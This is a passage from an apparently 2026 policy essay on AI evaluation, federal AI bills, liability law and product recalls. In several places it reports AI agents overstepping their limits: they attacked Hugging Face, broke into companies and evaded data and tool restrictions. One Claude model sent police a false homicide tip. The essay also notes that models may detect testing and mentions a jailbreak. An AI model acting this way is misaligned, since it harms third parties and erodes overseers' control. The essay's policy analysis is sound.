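2. One side starts an enclave. It gains the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for the signed fingerprint of its software and compares it with the one it expects. Neither sends anything secret until the two match.
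4. If necessary, the two sides exchange dummy versions of the model and the test, so that each can write code that will work with the other's.
5. Each side uploads its code and its secret material in encrypted form. It may black out parts of the code, but a program checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
6. Both sides approve the code. Only then does the enclave run the test, send the evaluator its results and shut down.

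The fifth step deals with the hardest part, which is assuring both sides that nothing will leak when they can't read all the code. Google's code contains trade secrets, and the evaluator's may too. Trask and colleagues reasoned that even secret code consists of many small operations that are not secret, such as adding two lists of numbers. An evaluator can therefore accept code it cannot read if it knows that every operation in it is harmless.

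AVERI used unreleased reserve questions from MLCommons, a consortium that designs AI tests. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the PySyft software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither evaluator saw the model's weights and that Google saw neither the questions nor the answers. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute had used only public material, including GPT-2, a model from 2019.

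The technical report acknowledges that the pilot fell short of the design. Google could not rebuild the model entirely from open components, so some of its code was not inspected, and AVERI accepted this. The enclave also ran on Google's own cloud, and Google's services took part in signing and verifying the fingerprint. In principle, an enclave is safe unless the cloud provider and the chip maker conspire, but here the cloud provider was also the company under test, the one an evaluator would least want to have to trust. Half of the report's thirty authors list Google as an affiliation, so an assessment by people outside the project would be useful.

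Encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost. MINT Research reports that the legal work and code reviews took more effort, and that AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI refuses money from the leading developers but accepts free use of their models, as METR does.

The method protects the questions from Google, but the model still receives them and may detect that it is being tested. Testing in an enclave also cannot show what an engineer knows or whether anyone monitors the company's internal agents. The method would be most useful to a government with questions too dangerous to share, such as those about weapons or computer networks. Google could still decide whether the test took place and what to do afterwards. AVERI gave its findings to the company in confidence, and the public never learned Gemini's score.

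### The federal bills

As of December 2026, Congress has three serious bills on advanced AI before it and has passed none. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

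The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists three sponsors from each party for the July version, which would have had licensed verification organisations assess large developers every six months. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill, and Obernolte, the Republican who led it with her, has not formally joined the new version. The new version still relies on verification organisations but contains no binding federal safety standards.

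Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses verification organisations, but a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the public or the company's own staff could use them. Testing before staff use matters because the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face was never on sale. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous one. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a developer's models improve, and includes a clause on developers' liability.

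Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. They say its main weakness is that most of it would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind named in the bill would have 72 hours to report it to the government. The payment rule, like Apollo's similar one, would leave the evaluator with a reason to keep its client happy. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder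 to stop a dangerous model than it is today, if a short list of permitted grounds for blocking a model replaced broader powers. The draft would also override some state laws.

The table compares these schemes. It has a dash for who would pay verification organisations under the federal bills, because Hashim and colleagues do not discuss this.

| Scheme | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | What follows from a bad result |
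|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invites METR | Mainly donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic decides |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer decides |
| UK institute's test of GPT-5.5 | The UK government runs the institute | Taxpayers | OpenAI | OpenAI decides |
| AVERI's test of Gemini | Google and AVERI agree | AVERI, without payment from Google | Google | AVERI tells Google in confidence |
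| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | State law requires an audit | The developer publishes a summary |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one, from a list the state approves | – | The developer | The law requires no evaluation |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department | The developer may | Federal law | The government can block a model on narrow grounds |
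| FRONTIER, revised | Verification organisations do the work | – | Federal law | The government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR | Verification organisations do the work | – | Federal law | The developer gets no licence |
| SAFE AI, draft | The government sends its own staff | The government | Federal law | The government can block the model |

Only SAFE would take all four choices away from the developer. It would give them to the government, which can also misuse an evaluation. The Pentagon has labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two have fought over the label in court. Officials could punish a company by misusing inspectors in its offices and a power to stop its products. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors who are free of political as well as commercial influence. The need for political independence is a reason to let an evaluator publish its evidence even when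 it works for the state.

SAFE would also need hundreds of people with rare skills, or at least many more than the government now has. The verification organisations in the other two bills could draw on METR, Apollo Research and similar groups from the first day, but these groups would bring all their ties to developers with them.

### The secret review of new models

The United States already has a voluntary form of government review. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. *Trump signs AI order after delay* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the final order allowed 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier version. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House said in August it had no plans to publish the framework it would use, and that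 only the companies that might take part would know the details.

In September, a coalition asked for the public release of the White House AI framework, arguing that Congress could hardly write rules for advanced AI without knowing which rules the administration was already applying (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had meanwhile requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get it. To Marcus's astonishment, the government promptly released 132 pages, which the group shared with him. The pages showed that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Officials had redacted nearly everything else of interest, and Marcus wondered whether the mostly blank pages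 might be the policy. The group's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told him that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption" and for avoidable mistakes, and that the lawsuit would continue.

Officials may have good reasons to hide some of this. A published list of hacking tests would help developers train for them and might also help hackers. But the government could keep its questions secret and still publish what it tests for, who does the testing and what result would lead it to object. AVERI's pilot shows that an evaluator can publish much of its method without revealing any questions.

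Marcus also remarked that the president opposes regulating AI while regulating it. Hashim and colleagues similarly describe MONITOR's licences as a formal version of what the administration already does. If they are right, companies treat a voluntary review as a condition of release. The secrecy would then be worse than it looks, because a developer the government turns down could not show that officials broke their own rules.

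Government redactions are easier to challenge than company redactions. Protect Democracy could take the government to court over the missing text, but someone who wants the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November report has no comparable right.

### Who has to prove what

The essay arguing that AI evaluation regimes are bad makes an objection that would apply even to a well-funded public evaluator. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

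1. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction.
2. They disagree widely about how likely this is, when it might happen and how to prevent it.
3. When experts disagree about whether a project might kill everyone, those who run it should have to show that it will not.
4. Evaluators start from the opposite assumption, that a company may carry on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous.
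5. Evaluators also admit that their tests cannot establish that a model is safe.

On this view, a clean report does harm. It means only that the evaluator found nothing, but the company may treat it as permission.

Readers who disagreed with the essay replied that evaluators had not reversed anything. Before METR existed, companies in countries such as the United States and Britain could already sell a new product unless a law forbade it, and those who wanted the law had to persuade legislators. These readers also argued that legislators find it easier to require something that already works, so evaluators make a strict law more likely. The federal bills give this argument some support, since two of the three would rely on outside organisations of the kind that now test models voluntarily. But none of the bills has passed, and meanwhile companies can cite the evaluators they already have.

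One reader cited the history of drug regulation, which supports both sides. Congress shifted the burden of proof to companies in stages, after two disasters. For a long time, American companies could sell almost any medicine without testing it. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Even then, a drug could go on sale after 60 days if the Food and Drug Administration had not objected. Congress did not require the agency's explicit approval, or proof that a drug worked, until 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad.

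The bills differ in the same way. Under FRONTIER, the government would have to act to stop a model, much as the drug agency had to act to stop a drug before 1962. Under MONITOR, the developer would have to wait for approval. SAFE combines the two approaches by requiring a model to meet set standards and also letting the government block it. Anthropic's draft puts the heaviest burden on the government, which could act only against a listed type of risk that is foreseeable and imminent.

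The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that after every available test, officials put the chance that a model is unacceptably dangerous at 10%. If officials have to show that the model is probably dangerous, the developer can release it, but if the developer has to show with 95% confidence that it is safe, the developer can't release it on the same evidence.

A simple calculation suggests where the line should be. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm if officials let a dangerous model out, and *D* the loss if they hold back a safe one. Blocking the model is better on average when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, which means when

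*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, officials should block a model that is more likely than not to be dangerous. If a wrong release would do 99 times as much harm as a wrong delay, they should block any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. The essay's demand therefore makes sense for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but much less sense for one that could do little harm. The formula doesn't supply values for *p* and *H*, which are mainly what people who disagree about AI disagree about.

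### What proof of safety would require

Drug approval is less absolute than the comparison suggests. A company shows that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular illness, at a particular dose, in patients like those in the trial. Regulators know that rarer harms may appear after the drug goes on sale.

The number of trials limits any such proof. If testers see no failures in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the probability of failure is below about 3/*n*. A drug trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of liver failure shows that the drug causes it in fewer than about one patient in 1,000. To show that an AI model does serious harm in fewer than one task in a million, a developer would need about three million tasks without a failure.

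Three million is a lot of patients, but a developer could run that many tasks with little computing, although somebody would have to grade the answers. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble those in real use, and that assumption fails for a general-purpose model. People use the same model for medical questions, software, legal advice and things its developer never thought of. Some users are attackers, who look for the one request that works. The UK institute found a jailbreak in GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert effort, and three million ordinary requests might never have revealed it.

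A convincing proof would require more than a large number of tests. The developer would have to state what the model is for, which tools it can use and who can access it, and the regulator would have to say how much harm is tolerable. Evaluators would have to test the final safeguards, with enough time for experts to attack them. They would need evidence that the model behaves the same way when it does not detect a test, which nobody can yet provide reliably. They would also have to repeat much of the work after each significant change.

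Some of this is possible now for narrow claims. A developer might show that a weak model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, because it fails every step of the work even with expert help. This is harder for a strong model that could do the harm, because the developer has to argue that it will not, or that the safeguards will stop it. Even the highest level of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*, if it were feasible, would establish only that the company had been honest about its model, and the company could still be mistaken.

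An agency that licensed models would have to decide how much of this evidence to require. If it required all of it, no leading developer could release its next model yet, which is roughly the outcome the essay argues for.

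## Liability as an alternative or an addition

Unlike a licensing agency, a court can wait until a model has hurt somebody and then decide whether its developer must pay. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for danger, and may test more thoroughly, bring in outsiders or delay a release without being ordered to. Liability could therefore do much of what the public now hopes evaluators will do. How well it works depends on what victims have to prove and how much the developer can pay.

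### Suing over a break-in

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test environment, breaks into a hospital's computers and destroys records that cost $5 million to restore. The hospital sues the developer.

If the hospital sues for negligence, it has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. Its lawyers would try to prove failures like those Marcus complained of in August, when he said OpenAI had neglected sandboxing and barely monitored its agents. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm. If $100,000 of monitoring would have removed a 10% chance of losing $5 million, the expected loss was $500,000 and the developer was careless not to pay for the monitoring. But if the developer took every reasonable precaution and the agent still got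 out, the hospital loses. American courts are also reluctant to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial, so the hospital would want to argue that destroyed records are damaged property.

Another limit, according to an essay in the magazine Noema, is that a negligence case examines how carefully the company built and ran its agent, and usually leaves out whether it was reasonable to build such an agent at all. The essay recommends strict liability, under which the victim doesn't have to prove fault. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay if the tiger hurts someone, however good the cage was. Under strict liability, the hospital would only have to show that the developer's agent did the damage, and that the damage came from the danger that sets such agents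 apart. However, American courts reserve strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting, that stay dangerous even when people are careful and that few people engage in. As more businesses use AI agents, it will be harder to show that few people engage in the activity.

Product liability applies only if a product was defective, which can mean that one copy has a flaw the others lack, that the whole design is dangerous, or that the seller left out a warning. In most American states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm. For example, the developer might have been able to make an agent that stops when it comes across a password it was not given. Lawyers often call product liability strict, but this test comes close to negligence. Product liability also fits the hospital's case badly, because the developer was still testing the agent and had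 not sold it to anyone. The hospital would have a better claim if a customer had bought the agent to organise the customer's own files.

Courts long hesitated to call software a product, but Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* suggests that their resistance is weakening. Apple paid hundreds of millions of dollars over software that managed iPhone batteries. In 2021, a federal appeals court let the parents of boys killed in a high-speed crash sue Snap over the design of a filter that showed how fast a user was travelling.

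### Hawley's question

At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Hawley wanted to rely on lawsuits like these because he expected the industry to capture the agency that Altman and Marcus had proposed. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked Altman. He proposed that Congress create a federal right of action so that anyone harmed by AI, including people given false medical or election information, could sue alone or in a class action. Altman seemed puzzled that this needed a new law and asked, "Can't people sue us?", according to Gizmodo.

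Marcus replied that the plan would make many lawyers wealthy but would be too slow. Hawley asked whether he thought it would be slower than Congress. Marcus said that in some ways it would be, because litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit was powerful in itself, and asked how IBM, which had also sent a witness, would like a $100 billion lawsuit. Marcus said he did not want to rule out lawsuits, but that existing law had gaps. He said nobody knew how copyright applied to AI, and the law had no way to deal with misinformation that an attacker produces by the billion.

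He also mentioned Section 230, part of a 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. It was unclear whether this protection covered text generated by a company's own model. The next month, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection, and Senator Ted Cruz blocked it that December, according to *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed*, from Senator Hawley's office.

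Hawley's joke about Congress still applies, since Congress has passed neither his right of action nor Marcus's agency. He was right that lawsuits can change a company's behaviour long before a verdict. But that effect depends on how likely the company's lawyers think it is to lose, and every gap Marcus named makes losing less likely.

### Liability as an argument against regulation

The dispute returned in September 2026, after Amodei called for a slower pace. David Sacks, a technology investor who was the White House's AI czar until March and still advises the president, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they wanted to. He wrote that the two companies could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks also told them to stop seeking an antitrust waiver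 and an approval process to replace product liability. He also doubted that METR was independent, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

A few days later, Sacks promoted an interview with Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. By Marcus's account, Lonsdale said that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, and then attacked regulation. At a Reuters event on 25 September, Lonsdale gave a reason for opposing it (Brock, 2026, *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*). "We don't want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy," he said of OpenAI and Anthropic. He owns a small stake in Anthropic, so he was arguing against a policy that he believes would entrench a company he has invested in.

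Marcus answered on 17 September with the post that called the choice a false dichotomy. He agreed entirely that companies should be liable, and noted that Hawley now supported both liability and regulation. He quoted Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who observed that the car, aircraft, drug and finance industries all have government standards, compliance checks, incident investigations and liability. He also quoted the investor Mark Cuban, who had told Sacks that somebody would have to pass new laws for AI or work out how to apply the old ones.

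Marcus went too far when he wrote that liability is "pointless" without the right regulation, because the hospital could sue for negligence under existing law. But regulation would make the hospital's case much easier. In many American courts, breaking a safety law counts as negligence or as evidence of it. If the law required the sandboxing that Marcus wants, the hospital could prove that the developer had none instead of arguing over what a careful developer does.

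Sacks is also less opposed to rules than Marcus's post suggests. He told Bloomberg on 14 September that standards for transparency and auditing would be a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview. In the same interview he endorsed Lina Khan's view that companies releasing unsafe models could face civil and even criminal cases. He mainly objects to requiring approval before release, and in June he warned on Fox Business that "an FDA for AI" could cost the United States its lead over China. Marcus has wanted roughly that kind of agency since the 2023 hearing, so the two disagree about prior approval, which is a narrower question than whether to regulate.

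Investors have not always favored liability. In 2024, Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called California's SB 1047 the worst of the hundreds of AI bills then under discussion because it would have made developers liable (Fortune, 2024). Sacks may not share Casado's view, but a legislator might ask those who now recommend liability which liability bill they would support.

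The more interesting argument for preferring liability is that it burdens small companies less than audits do. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column written mostly by Anthropic's Claude at Erick Erickson's request, argues that an audit costs a start-up about as much as it costs a large company, while liability grows with what a product does. This is true of damages but less so of legal fees. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, points out that defending a lawsuit is expensive even for a company that wins, which may be a particular problem for new entrants. It predicts that companies will respond by limiting what their models say, which would also deprive users of accurate information.

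In *The Real AI Fear*, Kessler (2026) cites carmakers as evidence that liability is "much more effective than regulation". German regulators approved BMW and Mercedes cars that let the driver look away from the road, but both companies paused the technology this year and went back to systems that the driver must supervise. The companies cited costs, but Kessler is convinced that they feared having to pay for crashes that courts would otherwise blame on the driver. If he is right, liability held back a product that regulators had allowed. The example does not show whether the regulators were too lenient or liability kept a useful and reasonably safe product off the road.

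### Shavell's four questions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out when liability works better and when regulation does. Regulation acts before the harm and liability after it, but both aim to make a company take precautions that are worth their cost. Shavell compared them by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. The answers differ greatly between the everyday harms of AI and the catastrophes that Amodei fears.

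| Shavell's question | A chatbot gives a patient a fatal dose | An agent's attack cuts off a city's power |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The developer, which can test its model on such questions | The developer knows the agent, but officials may know more about the power grid |
| Could the developer pay? | Almost certainly | Perhaps not |
| Would victims sue? | Probably, if the family finds the conversation | Only if someone traces the attack to the developer |
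| What does it cost to run? | Courts hear only the cases in which someone came to harm, while a regulator has to check every model | Either system costs little compared with the harm |

Liability has an advantage over regulation because a developer usually knows its own models better than officials do. Under liability, the developer can choose the cheapest effective precaution, whereas an agency might require an expensive one that does little. This advantage shrinks when the developer also lacks the relevant knowledge. OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it is unlikely to have weighed the cost of a lawsuit over the attack before then.

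Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that judges and state governments lack the technical expertise to apply liability consistently, and that different rules in each state would burden small developers. LawAI, a research organisation, replies that he understates both the limits of federal regulation and the advantages of liability. Frazier's point about expertise applies mainly to negligence, where the court has to decide which precautions were reasonable. Under strict liability, the court can leave that decision to the developer and only has to establish who caused the harm.

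Even that can be difficult. Shavell warned that companies escape lawsuits when harm is spread thinly over many people, takes years to appear or is hard to trace. Anthropic's models broke into three companies without anyone noticing, and the victims could not have sued over intrusions they didn't know about. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, writes that plaintiffs who do sue technology companies have had little success. She has little more confidence in government and would prefer to license AI engineers, as states license doctors.

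Shavell concluded that administrative costs and knowledge of the risks generally favor liability, while a company's inability to pay and its chance of escaping a lawsuit favor regulation. He recommended using both when all four factors matter. His conclusion supports Marcus's general position, but it also gives Sacks a good case for relying mostly on liability when a chatbot harms one identifiable user.

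### A $500 million precaution

Suppose a court would order a company to pay $100 billion, the sum Hawley mentioned to IBM, if its model caused that much harm. The company is worth $10 billion, and its model has a 1% chance of causing the harm. Spending $500 million on better security would remove the risk. These numbers are all hypothetical.

The expected harm is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so the precaution would leave society $500 million better off on average. But the developer cannot lose more than it has. After the disaster it would hand over its $10 billion and go bankrupt, and 1% of $10 billion is only $100 million. It would save $400 million on average by skipping the precaution. In general, a developer that thinks only of money takes a precaution costing *c* when

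*c* < *p* × min(*H*, *W*),

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* its size and *W* what the developer is worth. Strict liability does not help here, because a company that can't pay the damages gains nothing by arguing about whose fault they were.

With these numbers, the developer would have to be worth more than $50 billion for the security to be worth buying. The largest developers are worth far more than that, so they might buy it. But much of their value consists of expected future profits, and a company would earn few of those after a catastrophe it was to blame for. The problem also grows with the size of the disaster. A 0.01% chance of $10 trillion in harm has the same expected cost of $1 billion, but a developer would have to be worth over $5 trillion for the same precaution to be worthwhile.

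Companies also run out of money after much smaller harms. The chatbot company Character.AI, once valued at over $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of minors. The winning bid for its platform was a little over $32 million, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Anyone with an unpaid claim has to compete with the company's other creditors.

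Compulsory insurance could change the developer's decision. If the law required cover for the full $100 billion, an insurer that charged only the expected loss would charge the developer $1 billion without the security and almost nothing with it. The developer would then spend $500 million on the security to save almost $1 billion in premiums. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the security is in place.

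| Situation | Expected saving from the precaution | Does the developer spend $500 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Worth $10 billion, no insurance | $100 million | No |
| Worth $10 billion, $100 billion of cover, and the insurer can check | $1 billion | Yes |
| The same cover, but the insurer can't check | Nothing, since the premium stays the same | No |
| Worth $10 billion, with cover for only $10 billion, and the insurer can check | $200 million, half from a lower premium and half from the developer's own expected loss | No |
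| Still able to pay $100 billion after the disaster, and victims always win | $1 billion | Yes |
| The same, but victims win only 40% of the time | $400 million | No |

Insurance would therefore need evaluators too, but they could work for the insurer. An insurer that may have to pay $100 billion loses money if a report understates the risk, so it has good reason to hire a strict evaluator and to keep hiring it after unfavorable findings. This would reduce the evaluator's incentive to please the developer more than most conflict-of-interest rules do. The evaluator would still need access from the developer, which the insurer could make a condition of cover.

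Insurers probably would not sell so much cover. The world's insurers have recently paid somewhat more than $100 billion a year for all natural disasters, and they have long records of those from which to calculate premiums. Congress faced the same problem with nuclear power in 1957. An American nuclear plant now carries $500 million of private insurance, and after a serious accident the operators of all the reactors would have to contribute to a pool of about $16 billion. Their liability ends there. A similar pool would at least give AI developers a reason to watch each other.

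Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggested another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages when a small accident showed that a company had risked a much larger one. In the example, the developer has a 1% chance of owing $90 billion more than it has, so $900 million of the expected harm goes unpaid. If the same weakness had a 20% chance of causing a minor accident first, a court could make up for this by charging $4.5 billion after the minor accident, and the developer could afford that. But if the minor accident did only $50 million of damage, the penalty would be 90 times the harm. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few penalties of ten or more times the harm would be constitutional.

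Executives can go to prison even if their company can't pay damages, which makes Khan's mention of criminal cases relevant. But prosecutors would have to prove that the harm was more than an accident, so the threat would mostly affect executives who had ignored a clear warning.

### Suits, bills and the European directive

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. Their complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), and says its protections for young users lead the industry. These suits rest heavily on what OpenAI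 told its customers, so they would be a poor model for the hospital, which was never a customer and didn't rely on any promise.

American computer crime law doesn't help the hospital much either. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets hacking victims sue, but it requires intentional access, and nobody at the developer intended the break-in. The act also expressly rules out suits over negligently designed software.

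The SAFE AI draft would fill this gap. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a developer could no longer avoid liability by showing that nobody had told the agent to attack. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced a product liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would establish that an AI system is a product and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. It would also limit developers' use of terms of service to avoid liability. Because it is a product law, it would do more for users than for the victims of an agent that never went on sale.

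The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software sold on its own as a product from 9 December 2026. The victim has to prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not the maker's fault. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect when the product is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult for the victim. Free software is exempt unless it is supplied as part of a business.

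The directive would still not help the hospital, which would have to rely on national law. The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work. A patient harmed because the hospital had lost her records might have a claim.

Constantin described the directive as the choice Sacks wants, liability instead of an approval process. But Europe also has its AI Act, which imposes duties on the developers of advanced models, and an AI Office that can enforce them. Europe's example supports Marcus better than Sacks, since the same legislators adopted the directive and the Act within a few months of each other.

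Kahn warns that strict liability for every developer could curtail open-source AI and push developers into their customers' markets. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't stop a stranger from removing the safeguards, so it might stop publishing weights if it had to pay for any harm the stranger caused. A developer liable for how a law firm uses its model may decide to offer legal services itself so that it can control that use. A legislature could limit both effects by applying strict liability only to a developer's own agents and to models above a certain level of ability.

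### Evaluators' reports as evidence

If the hospital did sue for negligence, an evaluator's report could be its best evidence. METR warned in May 2026 that agents inside four companies could plausibly start a rogue deployment. A lawyer for a victim of OpenAI's July attack could cite the warning to show that the company should have foreseen something similar. American hearsay rules would not necessarily exclude it, because the lawyer would be using it to show that OpenAI had been warned, not that METR was right.

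Private reports could do even more damage. A confidentiality agreement between METR and a developer does not normally override a court order, so the hospital's lawyers might see findings that the company had redacted, and could compare METR's drafts with the published version. A judge could still forbid them to make trade secrets public. A developer could also cite a favorable report to show that it had taken care. The hospital's lawyers would then question METR's staff under oath about their friends at the company, their job talks and the free tokens, which would test METR's independence more thoroughly than any regulator now does.

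All this gives a developer a reason to keep evaluators out. If it invites METR in, METR finds a weakness, and an agent exploits it before the company has fixed it, the company looks worse in court than if it had never asked for the evaluation. Something similar has happened in computer security. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on how a hacker had stolen its customers' data. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that lawyers often tell the investigators of such break-ins to leave out recommendations, or to write no report at all, so the company learns less from the break-in.

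Strict liability would weaken this temptation to remain ignorant. Under a negligence rule, a developer can benefit from a lack of evidence about what it knew. If it has to pay for the harm regardless, ignorance only makes the harm more likely. Some temptation would remain, because juries can still add punitive damages when a company has ignored a warning.

A law requiring evaluation would stop developers from avoiding it, but it would not make their engineers speak frankly to an evaluator whose notes might be used in court. Aviation, Marcus's favorite example of an industry with both regulation and liability, addresses this problem by limiting how investigations can be used in lawsuits. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, and American law bars victims from using the board's conclusions in a suit for damages, although they can use the facts its investigators collect.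 A similar rule for embedded evaluators would let the hospital see which monitor had failed and when, but its own experts would have to persuade the jury that a careful developer would have fixed it.

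## Recalling an AI product

A court can make a developer pay for damage its agent has done, but the agent usually stays on sale during the lawsuit. Gary Marcus wants the White House to take such agents off the market first, through a temporary recall. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, posted on 10 October, Marcus (2026) wrote that the current agents "simply cannot be trusted" and should be off the market until someone fixes them, "just like a car with defective brakes".

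He had been moving towards this for some weeks. On 26 September, after Axios reported tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, Marcus (2026) complained in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* that the administration had ordered neither an investigation nor a product recall. Others had already suggested recalls for other AI products. In May, Bernstein (2026) applied the idea in *From bans to recalls* to companion chatbots, which she treated as a threat to public health and especially to children.

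### The incident behind the proposal

The day before Marcus's post, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It described how Anthropic's models had run commands on an outside server, worked around restrictions on data, evaded limits on their own web tool and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had done minimal harm.

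The false police tip, sent through a web form, drew the most attention. A Claude model was making up example tasks on random web pages and carrying them out, and on 18 July it sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The company discovered the tip on 28 September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October and that the police called the delay unacceptable.

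A recall from the market would not have prevented this, because the model was working for Anthropic, not a customer. Anthropic addressed the problem more directly by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Marcus infers that the agents on sale have the same fault. This is plausible, since customers often use the same models, though with different tasks and permissions. After more serious incidents earlier in the year, Anthropic judged the misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A carmaker may make a similar argument about its brakes, but a US government agency can investigate and disagree.

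### How a vehicle recall works

That agency is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls* describes the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Drivers report a problem. NHTSA needs no minimum number of complaints, and it also looks at manufacturers' data, anonymous tips and social media. Anyone may petition for an investigation, and the agency has to publish its reasons if it refuses.
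2. The agency investigates. Its staff compare the number and severity of the failures with the number of cars on the road, and they obtain records of crashes, injuries and warranty claims from the manufacturer.
3. If the investigator finds a safety defect, a panel of experts from across the agency reviews the case. The manufacturer may get a last chance to present new data before NHTSA formally asks for a recall.
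4. The manufacturer writes to every registered owner, using names from state motor vehicle offices, and explains the danger.
5. The manufacturer repairs or replaces the car free of charge, or refunds its price less depreciation.
6. NHTSA monitors how many owners respond and whether the repair is adequate, and can open a new investigation if it isn't.

If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order a recall and ask a federal court to enforce the order. If the manufacturer challenges the order, the agency has to prove that the defect exists and affects safety. The manufacturer doesn't have to repair anything during the case, although it may have to tell owners about the dispute.

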